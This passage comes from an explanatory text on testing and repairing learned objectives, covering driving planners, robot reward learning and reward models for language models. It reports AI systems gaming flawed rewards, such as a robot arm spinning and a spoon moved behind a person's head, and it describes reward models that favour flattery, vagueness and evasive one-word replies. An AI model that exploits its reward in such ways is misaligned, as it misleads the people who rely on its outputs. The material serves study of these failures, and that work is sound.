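Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) therefore made *saliency maps*, which show the pixels that mattered most, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*. Each of the network's image-processing layers contains filters that respond to patterns in different parts of the picture. Their method averages the filters' responses in each layer, enlarges the result from the last layer to fit the one before, multiplies the two together and repeats this until it gets back to the original image.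 The maps highlighted lane markings, the bottoms of cars and the grass at the edge of the road, but not a line belonging to a pedestrian crossing.

Bojarski and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted areas affected the steering. In 200 images, they moved those areas sideways and left everything else in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than the maps alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the result.

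This evidence is still limited. The researchers expanded the highlighted areas by 30 pixels before moving them, so the test doesn't isolate individual objects. The maps also leave out the network's final layers, which turn the detected patterns into a steering angle, so they can't show whether an object makes the car steer left or right. An engineer may also approve of a highlighted cue that later causes errors. Bojarski and colleagues considered grass at the edge of the road a sensible cue, like those that human drivers use, but relying on grass misled ALVINN at the bridge. An engineer has to test the network on a road without grass to find that fault.

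### ChauffeurNet: invented mistakes and extra penalties

Researchers at Waymo put more effort into changing the training. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous driving, divided into some 30 million examples. The network received drawings of the scene from above, with boxes for other road users, instead of camera images, and it produced a path for the car to follow. With plain cloning, the car still sometimes got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them.

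Bansal and colleagues made three main changes.

- They hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.
- They invented mistakes. Their program moved the car up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees in the middle of a recorded path, then drew a smooth path back. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road.
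- They added penalties for overlapping with other objects, leaving the road and straying from the intended path. The recordings contained no collisions, so the invented mistakes gave the collision penalty something to correct. In a random half of the examples, they turned off imitation altogether and trained only on the penalties and some supporting tasks.

They tested each version in simulation. In 20 situations with a parked car, the final version collided in 10%, while the others collided about half the time. When the car started off-centre on a bend, the plain clone never recovered and the final version always did. But the final version was sometimes too aggressive behind a slow car, and grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass it. A version that simply gave imitation less weight did better in that situation.

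Although the plain clone drove worse than the final version, it was better at predicting the paths of real drivers in new recordings. The more accurate imitator also performed worse in Pong.

The drawings also made it easy to test what caused the car's behavior, since a stop sign is much harder to remove convincingly from a camera recording. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 scenes with and without stop signs, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The car behaved correctly every time. However, these tests cover only the causes that someone thought to remove, and a car that stops for every stop sign may also stop for other things.

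The extra penalties are parts of an objective, but engineers can use them only during training. If the finished car passes too close to cyclists, they have to change the penalty or the examples and retrain the network, rather than just increase a weight and replan.

### Waymo's simple safety reward

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy both to match drivers' actions and to score well on a short, hand-written reward function. The reward is zero when the car is at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and at least a metre inside the edge of the road. It drops by one point for each metre the car falls short of either distance. A car 0.4 metres from a parked van and 0.5 metres from the edge would score −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1.

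During training, a second network called a *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from each action. The critic is learned, but it predicts a reward that people wrote, so it doesn't represent what human drivers want.

The training data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The table compares policies trained on the 10% of scenes most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its progress is measured relative to the human driver's.

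| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining imitation with a reward reduced failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all scenes, the combination had no advantage over that method, and the car made less progress. The policy trained only on the reward swerved more and accelerated abruptly, because the reward didn't cover comfort or the habits of normal driving. The combined policy learned these from imitation, without anyone having to describe them.

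Because the reward was explicit, some of the remaining problems were easy to explain. The reward did not encourage the car to keep moving, and adding a small bonus for progress made the car go noticeably further without making it much less safe. Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the better imitator by type. The combined policy had fewer cases of leaving the road or clipping objects, but seven of its failures came from moving into another lane, compared with none for the imitator. The reward had no term for staying in lane. Another 15 of the combined policy's failures were collisions in which a simulated vehicle hit the car. Some of these might not happen on a real road, because the simulated vehicles followed recorded paths and could not react.

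### Named concepts in a self-driving car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, introduced a newer approach that makes a neural planner's decisions pass through concepts that people can read. The system, CW-Net, scores concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" and displays them to the person behind the wheel.

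Momchil Tomov, one of the researchers, described the road tests in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026). He said the final decision depends only on the concept scores, whereas an explanation in ordinary language may be easy to understand but wrong about what the system did. Adding the concepts changed driving performance by less than 1%.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. In another test, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decision on the cyclist. A backup safety system had braked the car. The driver became more careful around cyclists, although the car's behaviour had given no reason for concern.

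These cases are good evidence that the display helps people find faults. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explained why the car braked, but it didn't mean that there was a vehicle. Engineers need tests to find out what a concept detects, because its name, like the name of a term in a reward function, only describes what it was meant to detect. The scores also describe the current situation and not the goal, so an engineer can learn that a nearby cyclist affected the decision, but not how much delay would outweigh giving the cyclist another half metre.

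### Robots that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position as input, and outputs movements. Like a cloned driving policy, it can act without an explicit objective, but engineers can also test how it responds when they change the instruction. If a robot picks up the cup whether the instruction mentions the cup or the spoon, it is probably responding to the scene rather than the words.

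Researchers have only recently started to trace how such models use their inputs. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that relatively little work of this kind had been done on robots, and explored steering the models through their internal activity. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no earlier systematic study of what happens inside these models when the instruction changes. It studied two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, partly through *activation patching*, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run into another and see whether the robot's action changes. This is the same kind of test as moving the highlighted pixels in PilotNet, but applied inside the network.

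It also describes a warning from Grant and colleagues, who studied five such models. Researchers often take the shortcut of averaging a model's internal activity over all the words, image patches and position readings in its input. An analysis tool could reconstruct this average accurately, but the average had lost information that the robot needed to act. Such a tool can therefore look accurate and still miss what controls the robot, so researchers need to check its results against the robot's movements.

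### The trade-off

Cloning avoids some of the problems of learned objectives. Designers don't need to list the features that matter, and the policy can learn driving habits that nobody would have thought to write down. Cloning also leaves no learned reward for an optimiser to exploit, so a cloned policy won't ride in circles to collect points, as the bicycle did.

Without an explicit objective, engineers can't change one preference and leave the rest alone. When the cloned car fails to move off at a green light, they also have no score to show whether its policy favours waiting or it has failed to recognise the light. These drawbacks may be acceptable for ordinary driving, where recordings are plentiful and varied. They are harder to accept in rare and dangerous situations, where the recordings offer little guidance and Lu and colleagues got the most benefit from a two-line reward.

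## Testing and repairing a learned objective

Waymo's two-line safety reward gives its best possible score to a car parked in the middle of an empty street, for as long as it stays there. An engineer can discover this by inventing a few drives and calculating their scores, without training a policy. The same test works on a learned reward function, even if nobody can interpret its parameters.

### Scoring a crash, a parked car and a finished trip

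Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for reward functions.

| Check | What to look for | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of for results | a fault |
| Order of preference | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | a fault |
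| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but at which driving still outscores staying parked | a fault |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | a fault |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter to people but don't affect the reward | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | a warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one learning program behaved well | a warning |
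| Incomplete description | No stated time step, discount factor or rule for ending a drive | a warning |

The engineer checks risk tolerance by scoring three drives: a successful one, one that ends in a collision and one in which the car stays parked. Knox and colleagues applied this check to a reward for crossing junctions that Isele and colleagues published in 2018. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits for the 20-second time limit.

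| Drive | Time penalty | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway across | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gets across | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

If the car gets across with probability p, driving and parking score the same when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore outscores parking even if the car crashes on 16% of its trips. Each trip is about 20 metres long, so that is a crash every 110 metres.

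The accepted risk also depends on numbers outside the reward function. In scenes with a blocked view, Isele and colleagues set the time limit at 60 seconds. A parked car then loses 3 points instead of 1, and if the other totals stay the same, driving scores higher than parking until the crash rate reaches 35%. An engineer couldn't work this out from the three weights alone. Yet only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. Knox and colleagues had to get the details missing from the other nine from the researchers.

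Nine of those ten papers allowed this calculation. In seven, a car that drove well and then crashed halfway scored higher than one that stayed parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre and subtracts about two for a crash in which the car leaves its lane. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores 501, and a car that stays parked scores 0.

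All nine rewards allowed the car to crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Even the strictest allowed a crash about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for those drivers. To match the teenagers' rate, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

One objection is that a program that still drives badly would learn never to move under such a large penalty. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward should describe what people want, regardless of how well the current policy drives.

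Of the 19 papers in the survey, 13 rewarded ways of driving, such as overtaking or steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a later journal version, Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) judged that all ten rewards they studied closely lacked at least one important attribute. All eight research groups that described their design process used trial and error. The helicopter engineers also changed weights after watching flights, but they could compare those flights with the pilot's. Without such a standard, a designer may fit the reward to the quirks of one learning program.

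Knox and colleagues suggest also applying the checks to learned rewards, as a partial evaluation. This matters most for crashes. A function learned from ordinary driving gives a crash a score that is mostly a guess, so an engineer should look at that score before optimising anything. The check for loopholes also works without reading parameters. The engineer takes a bad drive, edits it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the two scores. If the bad drive scores higher, there is probably a loophole.

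The checks cover only the drives that someone thinks of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards and argues that nobody can check by hand for every kind of unwanted behaviour in traffic. It proposes starting with programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenes.

### A short exam for reward functions

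Some questions are much more useful than others, which matters when an engineer can ask only a few. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out how to choose questions for a kind of driver's test, a short list meant to be one that every acceptable robot passes and every unacceptable one fails. A robot is acceptable if, wherever it starts, its policy earns a total within ε of the best possible under the person's reward function.

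They assumed that the person and the robot both use a weighted sum of the same features, and that the robot acts optimally under its own weights. Each good choice then sets a condition on the robot's weights w:

w · (feature totals after the best action − feature totals after a worse action) > 0

Weights that meet every condition are acceptable, even if they differ from the person's. Because the left side must be greater than zero, a reward of zero everywhere fails. Many conditions follow from others, and a standard calculation called linear programming removes the redundant ones.

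The three-route example shows how this shortens a test. Suppose an engineer will accept any planner that takes the paved road. With m for the weight on minutes and g for the weight on gravel, the paved road has to beat both alternatives:

10m > 8m + 2g and 10m > 7m + 5g

If m is negative, any weights that meet the first condition also meet the second, so the engineer only has to check whether the paved route scores higher than the mixed one. Weights of −1 and −2 pass, and weights of −1 and −0.5 fail. This test lets the engineer make the decision without knowing the weights.

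In a small grid world with a goal, plain ground and water, two comparisons between paths were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that the robot would go to the goal instead of wandering over more plain ground, and the other that it would cross plain ground instead of water. Brown and colleagues then tried a driving simulator, with a program answering the comparisons in place of a person. One test was perfectly accurate using only six of the program's 100 answered comparisons. In a pilot study with people's answers, accuracy was 72%. People may have judged the drives partly by things the features left out, or answered inconsistently.

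The tests are weaker when the engineer can see only the robot's actions. A robot that takes the right action once may take a different one the next time, so a finite number of observations can't prove exact alignment. The assumption of shared features is also strong. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can come from a neural network, but the engineer still has to know that the person's aims depend only on those features.

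### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Engineers who learn a reward from people's choices usually test it on comparisons held out of training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward function can do very well on this test and still produce very poor behaviour.

They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to a skilled policy to get good and bad attempts, and used the true reward to decide which attempt in each pair was better. A neural network then learned a reward function from 52,326 comparisons, using the standard model of choice:

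P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the total learned reward of an attempt. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Learned score, policy trained on learned reward | Learned score, policy trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
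|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In the two columns of learned scores, the bad policy scored higher than the successful one on every task, so the learned reward itself was wrong. If the only problem had been that the training program failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would still have scored higher. An engineer who has even one example of good behaviour can run this test.

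The test also rules out a different problem that produces similar behavior. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. A policy can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin even though its reward was correct, so changing the reward would not fix it.

In the feeding task, almost every training attempt approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimetres from the mouth, with positive numbers in front and negative numbers behind. The rules "a smaller distance is better" and "a smaller number is better" rank all attempts from the front in the same way. But a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth is at −20, which the second rule scores above a perfect delivery at 0. The network learned something close to the second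 rule, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

The robot arm in the reaching task folded up and spun. In the training data, fast movement went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The arm spun much faster than anything in the training data, so even this small weight produced a large score. Tien and colleagues found this by plotting how the learned reward responded to each input, alongside the range of values the input took as the robot moved. They needed both plots, because the weight looked harmless until they saw the range.

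They then varied the conditions to find out what made the problem worse.

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing joint angles and speeds from the reaching task improved the behaviour drastically. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the reward needs.
- **Errors in the choices.** When the simulated person made mistakes, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high but the resulting policies became much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
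- **Missing inputs.** When the reward network couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was necessary for judging the task but not for doing it.
- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right place, moves far enough and doesn't press too hard. More data and a larger network didn't help the reward network learn this. Adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had happened improved the results greatly.

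These are small networks and simulated tasks, so the success rates are a poor guide to how any particular robot would perform. But the main experiment had favourable conditions, with plentiful data, all the necessary inputs and choices based on the true reward, so careless human judges can't explain the failures. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not a sufficient test of a learned reward. Those comparisons come from the same kinds of attempts as the training data, while optimisation takes the robot into situations that those attempts don't cover.

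Distances between reward functions can mislead in the same way. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures this distance over a chosen sample of situations. Rewards learned from error-prone choices were closer to the true reward than those learned from error-free choices when the sample came from the training data, but further from it when the sample came from situations that the trained policies reached. An engineer therefore has to include the optimised policy's behaviour in the sample.

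Tien and colleagues tried to repair the learned objective by penalising the robot for leaving the situations in the training data. Performance got worse because the robot exploited the penalty too, though they suspect that other versions of the penalty could work. They also ran a preliminary test of collecting new comparisons during training, which resembles DAgger's use of the policy's own mistakes.

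### Treating a written reward as evidence

Crusher's engineers repaired bad costs by correcting or adding demonstrations. A reward function written by a designer can also serve as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The designer never thinks of lava, so the weight on lava is arbitrary, and a robot that optimizes this reward as written may drive through lava.

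Their method assumes only that the written reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind:

P(written weights, given true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in those environments)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program uses it to infer a probability for each possible set of true weights. In one version, the program plans with the written reward in the designer's environments, treats the resulting behaviour as an expert demonstration, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on it. Those environments had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, and the program remains uncertain about that weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward function may lie outside the set the designer had to choose from.

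The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the direct route crosses two cells of lava, a detour loses 4 points, and the plausible weights for each lava cell are −10, 0 and +10. The average weight is zero, so a planner that uses the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible weight instead. The direct route then scores −20 and the detour −4, so the robot takes the detour.

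In grid-world experiments, this method kept the robot away from lava far more reliably than following the written reward did. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed during design later disagreed, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted the ground into grass, dirt and target. The program then had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's output instead of the raw observations, which made it harder to identify what remained uncertain.

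The main drawback is excessive caution. A robot that avoids everything new will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The program also has to solve many planning problems, and its range of possible rewards must include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to using the remaining uncertainty well.

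The same reasoning can make a designer's work easier. A single reward for ten environments takes a lot of tuning, because a change that helps in one may hurt in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program treated these as evidence about one common reward. This was easier for designers than writing one reward for all the environments.

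### Finding scenes where candidate rewards disagree

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program choose which environment to show the designer next. Their method goes in a loop:

1. The designer writes weights that work in the current environments.
2. The program works out which true weights are plausible, as in inverse reward design.
3. It searches a large set of simulated environments for the one that would narrow down those weights the most.
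4. The designer watches what the current reward does there, revises it, and the loop starts again.

An environment is informative if the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in it. On an empty road, for example, a car drives the same way whether its reward penalises closeness to other cars lightly or heavily. With a slow car ahead and a traffic cone beside it, the two rewards may produce different manoeuvres, and the designer's reaction shows which reward is wrong.

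He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, using a reward with six features. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than showing the designers random scenes or the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes often repeated difficulties the designer had already dealt with, while one scene with only two other cars led to a crash.

They also asked 14 robotics experts to write rewards over four rounds. The experts' rewards led to fewer violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, when the program chose the scenes. In many of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the rules, though in several it narrowly avoided a collision. An engineer who searched only for broken rules would have missed these scenes.

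The evidence comes from a simple simulator and from experts at the researchers' own institution. The method can't reveal a fault that appears only outside its set of simulated environments, and it has to plan once for every combination of plausible reward and candidate scene. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to demonstrations, choosing the environments in which an expert performs the task so that the demonstrations are as informative as possible about the reward.

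### Pushing a robot arm

A person standing next to a robot may find it easier to push its arm than to edit its reward. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, or let the person move the arm and then resume the old plan. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed in 2017 that robots learn their objective from these pushes. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) develops this approach and contrasts it with methods that store only the corrected path. A corrected reward can also change how the robot moves on its next task.

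The calculation uses the feature gap again, this time between the path after the push and the path the robot had planned. In an invented example, a robot carries a mug over a laptop. Its reward has a weight of −1 on path length and 0 on closeness to the laptop. The planned path has a length of 10 and a closeness of 4. The person pushes the arm aside, which gives a length of 11 and a closeness of 1. The differences are +1 and −3, and adding a fifth of each to the weights gives new weights of −0.8 and −0.6. The pushed path now scores −9.4 and the original path −10.4, so the robot will keep away from the laptop in future.

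The update has also reduced the weight on keeping the path short, although the person expressed no opinion about path length. The push lengthened the path only because the arm had to go round the laptop. An engineer can catch such side effects by listing every weight that a correction changed and asking whether the person intended each change.

Several pushes can be harder to interpret than one, because a person may overshoot and then push the robot's arm partly back. A program that learns from each push separately would treat the push back as a new preference. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that learns from how the pushes relate to one another. Some earlier methods avoided the problem by learning from the final path after the person had finished, but then the robot can't improve while the person is still correcting it.

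### Teaching a missing feature

Suppose the reward for the robot with the mug has no term for closeness to the laptop. The program can still adjust the weight on path length after a push, but no value of that weight explains why the person pushed the arm in that direction. If the program changes the weight anyway, the robot learns to take longer paths everywhere and may still pass over the laptop.

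In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues treat a correction that the existing features can't explain as a sign that a feature is missing. The robot then prompts the person for *feature traces*, in which they guide its arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. The method assumes that the feature falls steadily from about 1 to about 0 along the way. It trains a neural network to reproduce this decline, adds the network's output to the list of features, and learns a weight for it from the correction.

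A trace contains much more information than a single comparison. A trace through 20 positions, for example, gives the program the order of all 190 pairs. The person also doesn't have to demonstrate the whole task or describe the feature in words.

The longer paper *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that study participants could teach good features in this way and found the procedure intuitive. The resulting rewards worked better in new situations than rewards from a deep network trained directly on the robot's raw state. This fits Tien and colleagues' result for scratching, where one well-chosen input helped more than additional data. The network may still have learned something other than closeness if every trace started on the same side of the laptop, so an engineer should display its output all around the laptop before relying on it.

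Most of these user studies measured how well people could teach or revise a reward, not whether an explanation of a reward helps people understand it. Kenny and colleagues' road tests did change a safety driver's understanding of the car, but their display explained the planner's decisions rather than a reward. A direct test would be to show people an explanation and ask them to predict which of two unfamiliar movements gets the higher reward. Asking whether the explanation seems clear would give weaker evidence, since the hand-trained cost maps in Ratliff and colleagues' experiment also looked right.

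### Reward models that watch robots

Teaching features one at a time is slow if a robot has to learn hundreds of tasks. Some researchers now use *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input, to judge from camera images how well a robot has done a task. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) built a benchmark for this from large collections of real robot recordings and trained two reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both scored short tasks better than much larger general models did.

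They also tested the larger model by optimising against it, the step that exposed the faults in Tien and colleagues' rewards. Real robots learned better policies from its scores than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. The robots did better still when people provided the rewards, although the larger model narrowed the gap.

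## Reading and testing reward models for language agents

When a robot arm folds up and spins, anyone watching can see that its reward function is wrong. A faulty reward for a language model may only make its answers slightly longer, vaguer or more flattering, which people can easily miss. Engineers therefore need to read and test the reward model itself, and researchers have tried versions of most of the practices used for helicopters and vehicles.

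### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or an AI system chooses the better response in each pair. Training uses the same model of choice as Tien and colleagues' robot rewards, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the loss for one comparison, which training tries to make small:

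loss = log(1 + exp(score of rejected response − score of chosen response))

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the actual choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores does not change the loss. A score of 3.2 therefore means little by itself, and an engineer cannot safely compare scores across prompts.

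Developers next train the language model to score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives response A 10% of the time and response B the other 90%, and β is 0.5. If a reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, training raises A's share to 45%. If a second reward model scores A 2 points higher, training raises A's share to 86%. Both reward models rank A above B, so they get the same result on a test that checks only rankings.

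Human comparisons are one source of reward for language agents. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also describes programs, such as unit tests and maths checkers, and AI graders, which may follow a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). Developers can combine these sources.

A reward model differs from a vehicle's cost function in several ways that affect inspection. Its features are thousands of unnamed activations, the numbers that pass through the network. It usually learns from comparisons rather than demonstrations. An off-road planner can find the lowest-cost route across a grid, but no program can find the highest-scoring essay, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows more than 16 billion replies of just two tokens. Training the language model amounts to a search for high scores, so it also finds responses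 that the reward model scores too highly.

### Changing one trait at a time

The helicopter engineers looked for the feature that differed most between their flights and the pilot's. The nearest counterpart for text is to change one trait of a response and compare the reward model's choice between the two versions with people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

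The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add one trait, such as jargon. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the model rewrite the result to remove the trait, then compared the two rewritten versions. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same comparisons, and three commercial language models used as graders.

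The reward models chose the list-formatted answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually chose it too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% of pairs across all five traits. An engineer who measured only the models' choices would have wrongly tried to fix list formatting first.

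The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the people who labelled the data chose that response 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the traits correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The commercial graders had a different weakness, choosing the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

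This method finds only the biases that someone thinks to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead used a program to propose explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses. The program then tested each explanation by editing the responses. Six possible biases remained after testing, each more specific than "length" or "confidence".

### Scoring every one-word reply

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, made something close to a cost map for text by limiting replies to one token. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

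Two models from the same developer gave very different results. One scored variants of "love" and "wonder" highest, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" received its second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear unusually often in the unsafe responses that people reject, so training lowers the score of the words themselves.

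The ten models also tended to give common words higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. A few evasive replies, such as "depends", scored well on both questions. An agent trained on such scores might learn to give evasive answers, though this experiment did not train one.

Some of these differences come from the language models that the reward models are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 54 questions. For positive questions, reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. The original language models showed the same difference before any reward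 training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on both, using the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because they were trained by a different method. The scores therefore combine the base model's leanings with people's choices, much as Wulfmeier and colleagues' cost maps combined hand-made rules with demonstrations. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found that the base model has a similarly lasting effect on how language models balance honesty against kindness.

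The one-word map is complete, but it covers a tiny part of what an agent might write. To examine longer replies, Christian and colleagues used a search method from jailbreak research that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. High-scoring replies of several tokens showed similar biases. This is some evidence that the map is representative of short replies, but we can infer little from it about a 2,000-word report or a long coding session.

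### Named criteria and partial credit

Some reward models again use named terms. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the one-word test, rates a response separately on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a second network sets the weight of each quality for the prompt. An engineer can read those weights, but the model still computes the "correctness" rating from unnamed activations. An AI grader also relies on unnamed activations when it decides whether a response meets a criterion in a rubric.

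A program can check simpler constraints exactly, such as a requirement that the response start with a verb. Even then, adding up correct scores can produce a poor training signal. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a small language model on prompts with two such constraints. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward.

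Their theory explains why. In the simplest case, training pushes up the score the model assigns internally to a response at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − the current average reward)

In an invented example, a model gives a fully correct response 1% of the time, a half-correct one 50% of the time, and a worthless one the rest of the time. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.26. Training pushes the model toward each response in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That push is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.007 for the correct response and 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the half-correct one, about 16 times as strong. As the half-correct response becomes more common, the model produces the correct one even less often and training stalls. With all-or-nothing rewards, the average is 0.01, so the push is positive for the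 correct response and negative for the half-correct one.

All-or-nothing rewards aren't always better than partial credit. When the two constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work, and in some other cases the model learned only with partial credit. So an engineer who reads the reward also has to know what the model can already do. Similarly, Crusher's costs depended on the planner that used them.

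### Searching for high scores

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training, so an engineer can read the selected responses within minutes and look for what they have in common. Increasing n strengthens the optimisation.

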